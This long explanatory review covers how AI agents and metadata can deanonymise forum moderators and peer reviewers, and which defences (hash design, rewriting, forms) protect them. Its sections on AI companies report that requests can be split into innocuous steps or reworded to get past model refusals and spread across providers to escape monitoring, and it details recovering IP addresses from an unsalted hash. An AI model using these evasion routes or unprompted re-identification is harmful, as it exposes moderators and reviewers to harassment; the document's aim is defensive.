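According to The Forward, Heritage employees said they planned to use facial recognition software and a database of hacked usernames and passwords. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Prepares for 'Increase in Threats' to US Editors* reports that one of the documents also mentioned "analyzing text patterns". If an editor used the same username or password on another site that was later breached, the stolen records in the hacked database might include an email address or a real name.

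These reports are evidence of a plan, but it is unclear whether Heritage carried it out or identified anyone. They do suggest that people outside universities might go to as much trouble as the experiments required. At least one well-funded organisation seems to have considered it, told potential donors about it, and been prepared to combine several methods. With an AI agent, the text-based part of such a plan would take much less work.

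The report had consequences even without a confirmed identification. 404 Media reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was building tools to help editors stay anonymous and expected to extend protections it had first used in countries with authoritarian governments. Wikipedia's editors later decided to blacklist Heritage's website, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Blacklist Heritage Foundation* (2025).

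### Whether AI companies can prevent it

Most people trying to identify a moderator would use a company's model. The company could train the model to refuse such requests, or it could watch for customers who make them. Refusals would be the simplest protection because moderators wouldn't have to do anything themselves.

Ko and colleagues measured how often models refuse to identify someone. They gave each of three models two small tables of invented people, one with identifiers and one without, and asked it to find the one person who appeared in both. The models declined on safety grounds in only about 5% of 360 attempts. GPT-5 refused most often, in a quarter of cases, when the request named a target and the clues were places and times. Ko and colleagues suggest that this combination looked more like surveillance.

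Even when asked only for an ordinary business analysis of the two tables, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 8. This matters for agents like the one in the matplotlib case, whose operator denied asking it to attack anyone, because an agent might work out who a moderator is while trying to understand why its post had disappeared. However, each table had only ten rows and the models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current agent would do the same with thousands of forum posts.

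A company can also give an agent standing instructions to protect people's anonymity. Ko and colleagues tested instructions that told the models not to match anonymous records with identified ones. When the request named a target, GPT-5's success rate fell from 85% to 2%, and Claude 4.5's fell from 98% to 3%. But Claude 4.5 also became much worse at the legitimate parts of its work. Its task completion score fell from 0.99 to 0.45, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

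Someone who wants a moderator's name can leave such instructions out. The instructions would be more useful in software that people install and barely supervise, because they would restrain an agent whose owner never meant it to identify anybody.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals or monitoring can stop a determined searcher, because each step of the search, such as summarising comments, comparing two biographies or ranking search results, looks like normal work. Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the task into harmless-looking steps like these. In an online summary of their work, Lermen and colleagues add that some agents refused to help, but that small changes to the request got around the refusals. Their interview test counted refusals together with cases in which the agent had no answer, so the results don't show how many of the 22 unnamed scientists were protected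 by a refusal.

Monitoring could work better than refusals against large searches, since a provider can look at everything one customer does. An account that summarises hundreds of strangers' posting histories and ranks possible names for each is unusual, even if each request looks innocent. But a person with a grudge needs only one name, and their few requests would look like those of a journalist or an employer checking a job applicant. A searcher can also spread the steps across companies, which would keep any one company from seeing the whole search. The LinkedIn test did this without trying to hide anything, using Google's model to find candidates, xAI's to choose one and OpenAI's to check the choice.

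Neither defence applies to models that people run on their own computers. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its training to refuse, and no provider sees what they ask it. Du and colleagues tested a local model by running AutoProfiler with Llama 3 on their own machines. They then asked GPT-4 to name celebrities from the inferred facts, and it named 86% correctly using Llama 3's facts and 92% using GPT-4's. Celebrities are easy to name, so neither figure would apply to a moderator, but the small gap suggests that Llama 3, the less restricted model, was nearly as good at collecting facts.

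AI companies have said little in public about these arguments. Du and colleagues told Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about their findings in December 2024, and also warned Reddit and Twitter. Li wrote to Anthropic the day after it released the interviews and asked it to withdraw them, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of the raw transcripts and had been free to leave out identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It did not say whether Claude should refuse such searches. Anthropic then clarified the description of the dataset, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. No provider seems to have published a response to the argument that harmless-looking steps make refusals and monitoring ineffective, although one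 of Lermen's co-authors, Nicholas Carlini, works at Anthropic.

Lermen and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting access to the posts themselves. A forum can limit how quickly a visitor reads user histories, detect automated copying and stop offering bulk downloads. These measures make it harder to search thousands of accounts, but they give less protection to a single moderator whose history a patient person could read in an afternoon. They also don't remove existing copies, such as the shared comment archives where Lermen and colleagues got some of their Reddit data.

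## Timing and metadata

Decisions, edits and uploaded files carry information besides their text, such as the time a moderator removed a post. A searcher can use this information to help identify even someone who posts only template notices. Moderators and reviewers cannot control most of it, because the platform decides what to record and show.

### What an action leaves behind

Timestamps are the most common trace. Many forums show the minute a moderator locked a discussion. Wikipedia's public logs list each deletion and block with its time and the moderator's username, and GitHub shows when an account closed a request. A few hundred timestamps show roughly when someone sleeps, whether they work at weekends and when they go on holiday, though a single one reveals almost nothing. Some forums publish their moderation decisions so that users can check for bias, and these logs may keep the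 timestamps even if they replace every username with "moderator".

Git, the program that keeps the history of a project's code, stores a name, an email address and a time zone with every saved change. A maintainer who uses a team account to close a request but merges the code from a personal laptop may put their own name in the public history a minute later.

Files can also contain their writer's name. Word processors attach the user's name to comments and tracked changes, and many programs copy a name from the computer's settings into a document's properties. A reviewer who returns an annotated manuscript may therefore reveal their name without knowing it.

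If a reviewer keeps the same reviewer number from paper to paper, a searcher can link their reviews without the tournament that Zhang and Zhang needed. If the system numbers a paper's three reviewers alphabetically, an author who learns all three names also learns who wrote which review.

### How coincidences add up

Suppose a searcher suspects that a forum moderator is a developer who posts elsewhere under her own name. For a moment picked at random, there is a 20% chance that the developer was publicly active within half an hour of it. The searcher lists 30 of the moderator's actions and finds that the developer was active within half an hour of 15 of them, compared with about six expected by chance.

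If the two people are unconnected and each action is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 15 coincidences:

P(15 or more) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30 − k), for k from 15 to 30

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 30 actions coincide. The sum is about 0.00023, or once in 4,300 cases.

In a pool of 20 people, this is strong evidence. If the other 19 are also active 20% of the time, the expected number of innocent people who match as well as the developer is 0.004. In a pool of 100,000, it is about 23. An AI agent makes the larger search practical because it can collect timestamps for thousands of accounts, but each added account increases the chance of a false match.

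A likelihood ratio also depends on how often the real moderator would produce the same result, which the figure of one in 4,300 leaves out. If the real moderator is publicly active around the time of half their moderating actions, they would reach 15 or more about 57% of the time, which makes the ratio about 2,500. By the formula for equally likely candidates, the chance that the developer is the moderator is 99% in the pool of 20 and about 2% in the pool of 100,000.

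A low count of coincidences doesn't rule anyone out, because someone who moderates late at night and posts under their own name at lunchtime would produce almost none.

### Shared hours and shared holidays

The calculation is seriously flawed because it assumes that people are active at random moments. The developer's 20% is an average over day and night. If she posts only during the same 12 hours each day, she is active near 40% of the moments in those hours and none of the others. A moderator in the same country probably works during those hours too, so the calculation should use 40% even if the two are strangers.

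| Hours that the two people share | Developer's rate in those hours | Chance of 15 or more by luck | Innocent matches in a pool of 20 | Innocent matches in a pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 20% | 1 in 4,300 | 0.004 | 23 |
| The same 16 waking hours | 30% | 1 in 59 | 0.3 | 1,700 |
| The same 12 hours | 40% | 1 in 6 | 3 | 17,500 |

(The last two columns assume that everyone in the pool keeps the same hours.)

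The evidence that looked decisive in a pool of 20 now fits about three innocent people.

Moderators also tend to work in sittings. If the 30 actions came from six evenings, with five actions on each, and the developer was online for three of those evenings, the searcher has six observations rather than 30. Three or more matches out of six happen by chance about one time in ten. Shared events can also produce misleading matches, because a new game release or a wave of spam can bring many forum members online at once, including moderators.

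Absences work in much the same way. Suppose a moderator is silent for three separate weeks in a year, and a candidate's public calendar shows them travelling in exactly those weeks. If one of the weeks contains Christmas and another contains the main conference in the candidate's field, most of the other candidates were away then too. Only the third week helps much to distinguish the candidate, and it would match by chance about one time in 50. The match is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if all 22,100 ways to pick three weeks out of 52 were equally likely.

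A lead moderator who receives an accusation based on timing can test it by shifting either the moderator's or the candidate's activity record by whole weeks and counting the coincidences again. The shift preserves times of day and days of the week but breaks any real connection between the two people. If the shifted records coincide nearly as often as the originals did, the two people only keep similar hours. A contradiction can be more useful than any number of coincidences. A candidate who was giving a talk while the moderator was arguing with a user is probably not the moderator, unless several people share the account.

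### Matching accounts by their hours

Timing can still be useful despite these problems. Researchers tested it on a large Irish discussion forum using "timeprints", profiles that record what share of a person's posts fall in each hour, part of the day, day of the week and month. They took up to 4,000 of the forum's busiest users in 2007 and randomly split each person's posts between two invented accounts. They then tried to match the accounts using timing alone, writing style alone, and both together.

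| Users | Right match by timing | Right match by style | Right match by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 89.6% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| 4,000 | 70.6% | 44.6% | 75.4% |

Timing did surprisingly better than style, but the random split helped it a great deal. If someone wrote ten posts in one evening, about five went to each invented account, so both accounts showed the same late nights, busy months and holidays. A moderator with a separate personal account would not divide their time so evenly. The style measurements were also fairly basic, even for the period.

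Accuracy also depended on the number of posts. In a related test with 200 candidates, it was below 20% with 100 posts per person and above 80% with 500. A busy moderator passes 500 actions quickly, while a reviewer who submits five reviews a year, most of them just before a shared deadline, leaves almost no pattern to match. Timing is therefore mainly a danger to moderators and maintainers.

Someone who changes the hours when they are active may still be recognisable by the gaps between their actions. In records from Wikipedia, Twitter and Enron's email, individuals had distinctive patterns of short and long gaps. These patterns tended to persist for years, even after a long break.

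### Guessing a time zone

The hours when someone is active can also suggest where they live. In *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026) inferred the time zones of Reddit communities from hourly comment counts alone. They tested their methods on 1,134 communities devoted to particular places, whose time zones they could look up.

The simplest method tested finds the quietest hour of the day and assumes that it is 4 a.m. local time. It gave the exact time zone for 22% of communities and was off by about an hour on average. A better method compares a community's whole daily activity pattern with those of communities in known time zones. It gave the exact zone for 74% and was off by about half an hour on average. Guesses based only on how common each zone was were exactly right for 13% and off by more than four and a half hours on average. A few thousand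 comments at most were enough for nearly the best results.

Odd habits average out across a community but not in one moderator's record. The invented moderator who works nights as a hospital pharmacist, for example, would seem to live several time zones away. Della Negra and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts to locate individual users combined timing with other clues because one person's activity is too sparse and irregular to use alone. They also describe work on individual bedtimes on Reddit, which started from known time zones.

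La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2018) had earlier applied the idea to forums on the dark web, which people can reach only through anonymity software. Their paper, *Time-Zone Geolocation of Crowds in the Dark Web*, estimates the time zones of crowds of visitors and explicitly excludes individual users. Della Negra and colleagues point out that it covers only four forums and does little to check its results. Neither study shows that a searcher could reliably find one moderator's time zone.

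The method in the Reddit study placed the community about Pyongyang on roughly the wrong side of the world, because North Korea restricts internet access and the community's members live elsewhere. A moderation account shared by people in London and Sydney would mislead a searcher in a similar way. Even a correct time zone only reduces the number of people who could be behind an account.

### The usernames on an economics forum

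Metadata compromised the anonymity of Economics Job Market Rumors (EJMR), an unsigned message board about economics and its academic job market. *Anonymity and Identity Online* (Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen, 2024) showed that the site's own usernames revealed the IP addresses behind most of its posts (an IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet). EJMR's posters were not reviewers or moderators, but a review system could easily contain the same design error.

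The site gave most users, who had not chosen a name, a four-character code that stayed the same within one topic and changed in the next. Readers could follow a conversation, but in principle they could not link one person's posts across topics. The site's administrator was confident enough to offer a million dollars to anyone who could guess his IP address.

The software made a code by joining the topic's number to the user's IP address, putting the result through a hash function, and displaying four characters of the output. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and nobody can practically reverse it. The topic number was public, and the software added no secret value to the input. Ederer and colleagues guessed the method after a short search and checked it against three posts of their own.

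An attacker can find the input to a hash by trying every possibility. The site accepted only IPv4 addresses, of which there are about 4.3 billion. A four-character code has 65,536 possible values, so a user's code in one topic would match about 65,000 addresses. If the same user posted in a second topic, only about one wrong address would be expected to match both codes.

Outsiders did not know which codes in different topics came from the same address, so Ederer and colleagues took each week's posts and counted how many codes each address could have produced. They repeated the count over periods of about one month and three months to catch less active users. An address that someone had actually posted from matched far more codes than expected by chance, and posting in roughly a dozen topics in one week was enough for it to stand out.

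There were so many candidates that accepting odds of one in 4,300, as in the developer's case, would have matched about a million wrong addresses. Ederer and colleagues therefore required odds of around one in 100 billion for the longer periods and one in 7 billion for a single week. They set these limits by running the procedure on the wrong four characters of each hash, where any match had to be accidental, and tightening the threshold until no matches remained.

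Ederer and colleagues recovered 47,630 IP addresses and tied 4.69 million posts to them, which is 66.1% of all 7.1 million posts and 67.9% of those with a usable topic number and username. The matches seem reliable because the procedure assigned no posts to reserved addresses, which make up about 14% of all IP addresses and should never appear on the public internet. Careless matching would have assigned many posts to them. The posts also tended to appear during working and daytime hours at the addresses' locations. The most likely remaining error is assigning a few of other people's posts to a very active address, which Ederer and colleagues estimate affects about 0.2% of posts for the busiest address.

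### What the design error teaches

The site had hidden the IP address with a hash that anyone could compute. Adding a secret key to the address before hashing it would have stopped outsiders from testing addresses for as long as the key stayed secret. It would have been safer still against outsiders to assign random codes and keep a private table of each user's code in each topic, because a random code contains no information about the IP address.

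Until July 2013, the site stored the whole hash for each post, which is enough to identify the address behind it. The administrator once published a screenshot showing 15 of these hashes. After users complained, he began storing only the four displayed characters. This gave little protection, because a searcher then needed several posts instead of one, and people on the site posted every day.

The same mistake would be much worse in peer review. If a conference system made each reviewer's label from the paper's number and the reviewer's email address, with no secret value, an author who knew the method could calculate the labels for everyone on a 60-member committee in under a second. The chance that another member shared the reviewer's four-character label would be less than one in 1,000, so one review would be enough to identify its writer if a committee member wrote it. Checking the 4.3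 billion possible IP addresses for EJMR took a lot of computing, though Ederer and colleagues estimate that someone could repeat the work for about $1,000.

Keeping the scheme secret was no defence either. The site changed it on 17 May 2023, the day after the paper's abstract appeared, and again on 21 July, the day after the first public presentation. Neither change could protect the old posts, because other people had copies of the pages.

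### What an address reveals about a person

Ederer and colleagues could see the approximate location of most IP addresses and the organisation that ran each network. About 15% of the posts they could locate came from university networks, including all the top-ranked American universities. Others came from government agencies and companies. This contradicted the common claim that the forum's users were not really economists.

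An IP address does not show who was typing. Home IP addresses are reassigned, thousands of phones can share one address, and some people route their connection through another country. The paper states that "IP addresses are not people" and that nothing in it should be read as identifying anyone. A footnote acknowledges, however, that linking several posts from one address reveals more about the writer and can sometimes identify a specific person.

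That concession matters because an address can link hundreds of posts that the codes had kept separate, giving a searcher the kind of history that Lermen and colleagues used. A university may also know which office or account used an address at a given time.

Post totals can also expose people. Ederer and colleagues published counts for every university network with more than 100 posts, including some at small colleges. If an economics department has only a few members, colleagues may start guessing who wrote several thousand posts, and they may guess wrongly because students and staff use the same network.

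### The ethical dispute

The forum had a reputation for abuse, some of it aimed at named economists. Automatic classifiers labelled about 11.8% of posts as toxic, 3.3% as misogynistic and 3.1% as hate speech. Ederer and colleagues wanted to know how widespread the abuse was in the profession, and asking the people who wrote it was unlikely to tell them.

Critics objected that the method exposed everyone. In *The EJMR doxxing issue* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that revealing posters' IP addresses seemed wrong to him, though he did not read the forum. Times Higher Education's *‘Toxic’ anonymous online posts linked to university IP addresses* quotes a statement that called it deeply unethical and possibly illegal to try to expose mostly "good natured users". Fortune (2023) reported fears of a "witch hunt".

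The researchers answered that this was neither hacking nor doxing (publishing someone's identity or private details to expose them). In *Response to “The Silent Revolution”*, Ederer (2023) repeated to two critics that the study had used only public pages. Yale's office for research on human subjects had allowed the analysis, and Goldsmith-Pinkham told the Associated Press that the team did not plan to release anything that identified individuals. The only IP address printed in the paper is the one behind the administrator's million-dollar challenge. The team published a follow-up study of the same forum, *Anonymous Attention and Abuse* (2025), under the same ethics approval.

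The fact that every page was public answers only part of the objection, because the connection between the pages was not public, and users had relied on the site's assurance that nobody could make it. The critics are right that most of the people affected had probably written nothing abusive. But the weakness had been visible for ten years, and someone less careful could have exploited it without publishing a paper.

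Researchers with good intentions can also leak files by accident. According to Times Higher Education, Goldsmith-Pinkham said that the draft had been stored privately online, but it ended up on GitHub, and at least one professor outside the team downloaded it and shared it on Twitter. A draft is much less dangerous than a list of addresses, but anyone who makes such a list has to protect it from the same kind of accident.

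### An inventory for platform owners

A software fault can expose names that a platform meant to keep confidential, as happened at OpenReview, but the traces below can leak even when the software works as intended. The owner should look for them on the site while logged out, and also in notification emails, data feeds and bulk downloads, which may carry more exact times than the web page. The traces in the first four rows are listed first because they can reveal a name without any statistics.

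| Trace | What it can reveal | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Files from reviewers | A name in comments, tracked changes or document properties | Does the system remove these before the author receives the file? |
| Code history | A maintainer's name, email address and time zone | Do changes merged for the team carry a personal name? |
| Codes calculated from personal data | An IP or email address | Could an outsider repeat the calculation by trying every address or every committee member? |
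| Order of reviewers | Who wrote which review, once the names are known | Does the numbering follow the alphabet or the order of invitation? |
| Reviewer numbers | Which reviews share a writer | Does the same number appear on more than one paper, or in more than one year? |
| Moderation logs | Which account acted, when and how often | Does the public need the username and the minute, or only the decision and the reason? |
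| Decision and edit times | Working hours, sittings and coincidences with other accounts | Would the date alone do, or could the platform release decisions later in batches? |
| "Last seen" and "online now" labels | Hours of activity even when the person posts nothing | Can moderators switch these off, and are they off by default? |
| Rotas and holiday notices | Who was on duty when a decision appeared | Can people outside the team read them? |
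| Old copies | Anything the platform used to show | Which of these traces did earlier versions of the site publish, and for how long? |

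## Rewriting text to hide its author

Text still reflects its writer's habits, opinions and knowledge after names are removed from files and timestamps are blurred. Reviewers can disguise their style by hand, translate a review into another language and back, or have a language model rewrite it. A venue can also replace most of the free text with a form. Rewriting hides style much better than content, and someone using a language model to identify the writer can draw on both.

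### Disguising style by hand

Adversarial stylometry is the deliberate disguise of writing style. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) studied two ways people can do this themselves, by trying to write differently from usual (obfuscation) or by copying another writer's style (imitation).

Both methods had what the paper calls a "devastating effect" on the software of the time. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, a 2019 survey, reports that every program became much less accurate and only one still did better than chance. *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, an earlier paper by Brennan and Greenstadt, found that obfuscation made the software no more accurate than random guessing and that imitation succeeded 68% to 91% of the time. The participants knew nothing about stylometry and spent only 30 to 40 minutes on the task.

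These results predate language models, so they are weak evidence about what a searcher could do today. Disguising six reviews by hand, at 35 minutes each, would also add three and a half hours of tiring work. Even then, a reviewer who remembers to avoid "whilst" may still use commas in their usual way.

Writers who disguise their text by hand control its meaning, so little of it has to be lost, and nobody else has to see the draft. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026) argues that this method deserves attention even if software proves better at disguising text.

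If a reviewer hides by copying another committee member's style, an author who tries to identify the reviewer will blame that member. Nanavati and colleagues suggested a tool that could help reviewers do this, but a chair should forbid it.

### Into German and back

Translating a text into another language and back replaces some of the writer's words and word order with the software's. Nanavati and colleagues used Bing Translator to translate the reviews by 16 students in their second class into German and back. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 62% when it trained on half of the texts, and from 85% to 66% when it trained on four-fifths.

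That is a real reduction, but 62% is still about ten times the rate of random guessing. The classifier seems to have been trained on translated reviews too, and a searcher could do the same by putting old samples through the same translator.

The translation also damaged the reviews. In the sample that Nanavati and colleagues print, a complaint that passwords in a computer's memory are "not explicitly cleared" came back as "not explicitly disabled", which could send an author looking for a setting to switch off. Translating through a more distant language, or through several in turn, would hide more of the style but also damage the reviews more.

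*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) works through an example with 17 candidates and about 6,500 words of known writing from each. Authorship identification software ranked the true writer of a text first. After an offline translator put the text into German and back, changing only a handful of words, the software ranked the writer third. This is only one text, and a searcher would still look closely at the third of 17 candidates. Translators have improved since 2011, but better ones may protect less because they return more of the original wording.

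In the 2011 test, when Nanavati and colleagues translated only one reviewer's texts, that reviewer became trivially easy for the classifier and human readers to identify, because nobody else wrote in that garbled English. The same problem affects any method that leaves a visible trace. If a searcher knows that three of 12 candidates use a rewriting tool, a visibly rewritten review has only three likely writers, but it would have 12 if the venue rewrote every review. Text normalization should therefore cover everyone, because making it optional may expose the people who most want protection.

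### What a language model does to style

A language model can rewrite a review without garbling it. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) measured how much of a writer's style survives. Two programs for identifying authors were trained on people's original texts, then tested on other texts by the same people, both before and after a small language model rewrote them "for clarity and professionalism". One program counted short runs of letters and words. The other, LUAR, is a neural network that responds more to style.

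| Texts | Writers | Counting program, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81% → 43% | 82% → 15% |
| Work emails | 20 | 94% → 65% | 71% → 19% |
| News articles | 25 | 91% → 81% | 71% → 70% |

The paper emphasises LUAR's drop of 66.5 percentage points on blogs, but a searcher can use whichever program works best, and the cruder one still named the right blogger 43% of the time. The news articles were nearly as identifiable after rewriting as before, because each journalist covered one subject. Reviewers also tend to stay within a specialty, so the news figures may be a better guide to peer review than the blog figures.

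How well rewriting hides the author depends heavily on how much the model changes. When the model corrected only grammar and spelling, the counting program lost just 5 points on the blogs. When Malik and Awan told the model to improve the writing but keep the author's voice, it still removed most of what LUAR relied on. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash gave broadly similar results to the small model.

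Rewriting also makes it less useful to have several texts known to be by the same person when trying to identify that person. The authorship model LUAR identified all 20 bloggers when it had eight original posts from each, but its accuracy levelled off near 50% with rewritten posts, however many it had.

Malik and Awan trained the programs in this study only on original writing. A committee member who has kept colleagues' unedited reviews and then receives a rewritten one is in a similar position. Someone trying to identify the reviewer might do better by first putting the old reviews through the same model, but Malik and Awan did not test this.

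### Rewriting guided by an attacker

An ordinary request to paraphrase doesn't specify which writing habits could identify the author. Zhang and Zhang had SALA, the agent that compares news articles with journalists' earlier work, list the features that had pointed to the writer, such as long sentences or favourite technical terms. They then turned the list into rewriting instructions.

| Version of the article | One target journalist (F1) | Right journalist in the top three |
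|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

In the first test, attributing every article to the target would score 0.667, so SALA's result after guided rewriting was no longer useful. In the second, where the agent had to find the journalist in a database, a plain paraphrase alone provided most of the protection.

Zhang and Zhang checked whether rewriting preserved the meaning only by comparing embeddings, which is a weak test for a review. "The proof is wrong" and "the proof may be incomplete" would probably get similar embeddings, but an editor would treat them very differently. They also tested the rewritten text against SALA, the same attacker that had guided the rewriting, and a different attacker might detect writing habits that SALA had missed.

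Other evidence suggests that the choice of rewriting method matters less than expected. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested rewritten student posts against three attackers, some that counted features of style and some that used neural networks. Its own method lowered the risk from every attacker on all three collections of posts, but on two of the collections, nearly all the rewriting methods compared did about equally well.

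### Removing personal facts

A text's content can identify its author even after its style has been changed. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Reddit user who walked past to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, so software that masks names and addresses would leave it unchanged, but the shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona.

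Staab and colleagues use two language models to find and rewrite such clues. The first guesses the writer's age, sex, job, location and four other attributes from a text. The second uses these guesses to rewrite the passages that led to them. Both steps are then repeated on the new version.

GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of personal attributes correctly from the original comments of 426 Reddit users. Microsoft's commercial masking tool reduced this to 66.3%. Three rounds of guided rewriting reduced it to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%. A plain paraphrasing model barely helped. Precise facts were the easiest to hide. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 guessed the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the right country.

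The text lost more of its meaning with each round of rewriting. On a scale from 0 to 1, human readers scored the preserved meaning at 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three, compared with 0.47 for the masking tool. They were judging invented conversations, where vaguer wording does little harm, but it might make an objection in a review useless.

### Attackers that search the web

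In that test, GPT-4 had only the text to work from. An agent with web access can also look up a project or a conference talk, so it is harder to list in advance which details need hiding. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system built for this case. A model with web search first lists the details in a text that could lead to its writer. AURA then masks those details, writes several possible replacements, and keeps the version that reveals the least about the writer. If versions tie, it keeps the one that loses the least content.

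They tested it on 53 of the Anthropic interviews, chosen because an agent had already matched them to a person or a small group. Three models then tried to identify the interviewees again from the rewritten transcripts. The last column shows how many pairs of a fact about the person and something they said could still be recovered.

| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, dates and similar items | 26–40 | 96% |
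| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, with the list made for each text | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Heavy random word replacement | 0 | 0% |

The detailed instructions, which told the model what to change and what to preserve, protected fewer people than the brief ones. A chair who carefully instructs the model to keep every substantive point may also be keeping clues to the reviewer's identity. AURA did much better, but human readers judged only about 87% of the rewrites they compared to be faithful to the original. If the same rate held for reviews, a conference with 1,000 reviews would send out about 130 that misstated something, unless the reviewers checked the new versions.

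Masking names and paraphrasing text work less well against stronger attackers. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview was based on. They tested several defences on 143 interviews where at least one of their attackers had identified the person. Across 12 model set-ups, the average success rate was 75.1% with no protection, 62.0% with names masked, and 45.9% with names masked and the text paraphrased. The best attackers still identified about two-thirds of the people after both steps.

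Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34.2%. But some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. At least one attacker succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. A reviewer shouldn't use this method in any case, because it puts false statements into the record and may lead the searcher to someone uninvolved in the review.

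Both members of this team also worked on AURA but did not include it in the comparison, so its low counts may not hold against the team's strongest attackers. No one seems to have published a test of whether modern rewriting protects peer reviewers from a model that can name them from a single text. Of these experiments, only the 2011 German translation used real reviews.

### One review in two passes

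An invented review shows what each kind of rewriting removes. The paper under review estimates the number of fish in a river from traces of DNA in the water.

> Whilst the sampling is impressive, I'm frankly not convinced. In our 2019 survey of the Tay, fish DNA drifted nearly 10 km downstream, so a positive sample doesn't prove there were fish at that site. Lastly, the authors ignore Moreau's drift model, which would halve their estimates. Reject, I'm afraid.

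The first pass changes only the style:

> The sampling is extensive, but the conclusions are not convincing. In our 2019 survey of the Tay, fish DNA drifted nearly 10 km downstream, so a positive sample does not prove that fish were at that site. The paper also omits Moreau's drift model, which would halve the estimates. I recommend rejection.

The rewrite removes "Whilst", "frankly", "Lastly" and "I'm afraid", which leaves much less evidence for a program that counts such phrases. It would hardly hinder an AI agent, which could search for the 2019 survey and compare its authors with the committee list. If only one of the 12 candidates worked on the survey, the agent has identified the reviewer.

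The second pass removes details that point to the reviewer:

> The sampling is extensive, but the conclusions are not convincing. Fish DNA can drift several kilometres downstream, so a positive sample does not prove that fish were present at that site. The paper does not correct for this drift, and doing so could lower the estimates considerably. I recommend rejection.

The rewritten review no longer mentions the survey or the model, but it is still a negative opinion from someone who knows how DNA moves in rivers. No rewriting can remove that clue without also removing the objection. If four of the 12 candidates study how DNA moves in rivers, each now has a 25% chance of being the reviewer, compared with 8% before anyone read the review.

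The authors also no longer learn how far the DNA drifted, which model to use, or that their estimates may be twice as high as they should be. The reviewer could give the editor these details in the confidential comments and let the editor decide what to pass on. If the survey has been published, changing "our 2019 survey" to "a 2019 survey" would keep the evidence and leave only a request to cite someone's work, which is a much weaker clue to the reviewer's identity.

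### Forms with little free text

A form can ask the reviewer to choose from fixed answers, such as "The conclusions do not follow from the data", and allow a sentence or two of explanation. The fixed answers contain no personal style. No published study seems to have measured how much this protects reviewers, though short reviews are generally harder to attribute.

A reviewer's choices can still help identify her after the text is rewritten. Suppose one reviewer gives the lowest score in half of her reviews and the other candidates do so in a tenth of theirs. A lowest score then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in her favour, which raises her probability of being the reviewer to 31% if there are 12 equally likely candidates. Only someone who has seen her earlier scores could use this, but her colleagues on other committees may have seen dozens. The reviewer's rating of her own expertise is another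 clue if the form shows it to authors.

Forms with fixed answers suit moderation better than peer review. "Removed under rule 4: advertising" is enough explanation for most users, but a reviewer who finds a gap in a proof has to explain where it is, which a fixed answer can't cover. For papers, a reasonable compromise is to use fixed answers for routine judgements and free text for specific errors, and the venue can then normalize the free text.

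### Sending a confidential report to an outside model

A review discusses unpublished work, and the authors haven't agreed to share it with an AI company. If the reviewer uses a personal account to have the review rewritten, the company may also store the text alongside the reviewer's name, creating a new record that could reveal who wrote it.

Running the model on the reviewer's or the venue's own machine avoids this. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a study of ways to obscure style, ran a model locally for this reason. Such models seem good enough. In Staab and colleagues' tests, the freely available Llama 3.1 nearly matched GPT-4, and the main model in Malik and Awan's study was small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

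AURA is harder to use on confidential reviews. It can mask and rewrite text with models that run locally, and these kept slightly more content than GPT-4.1 did. But it made its list of risky details with a model that searches the web, and searching for a phrase from a review sends that phrase to the search company. A venue could skip this step and use a fixed list of eight attributes, but more people would then be identifiable (between 3 and 14 of the 53, depending on the models).

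Nanavati and colleagues half-seriously mention asking a student to rewrite the review. This has a similar problem, because the student reads a review of a confidential paper and learns who the reviewer is.

### Rules on AI in reviewing

Many venues now restrict how reviewers use language models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule that reviewers may use a model only to polish, paraphrase or correct the grammar of a review they wrote themselves. This rule would usually allow normalizing style. It might not allow removing or generalizing facts, because that changes the information the paper's authors receive. A rule that allowed only grammar correction would be of little use for anonymity, since correcting grammar hides almost nothing about the reviewer.

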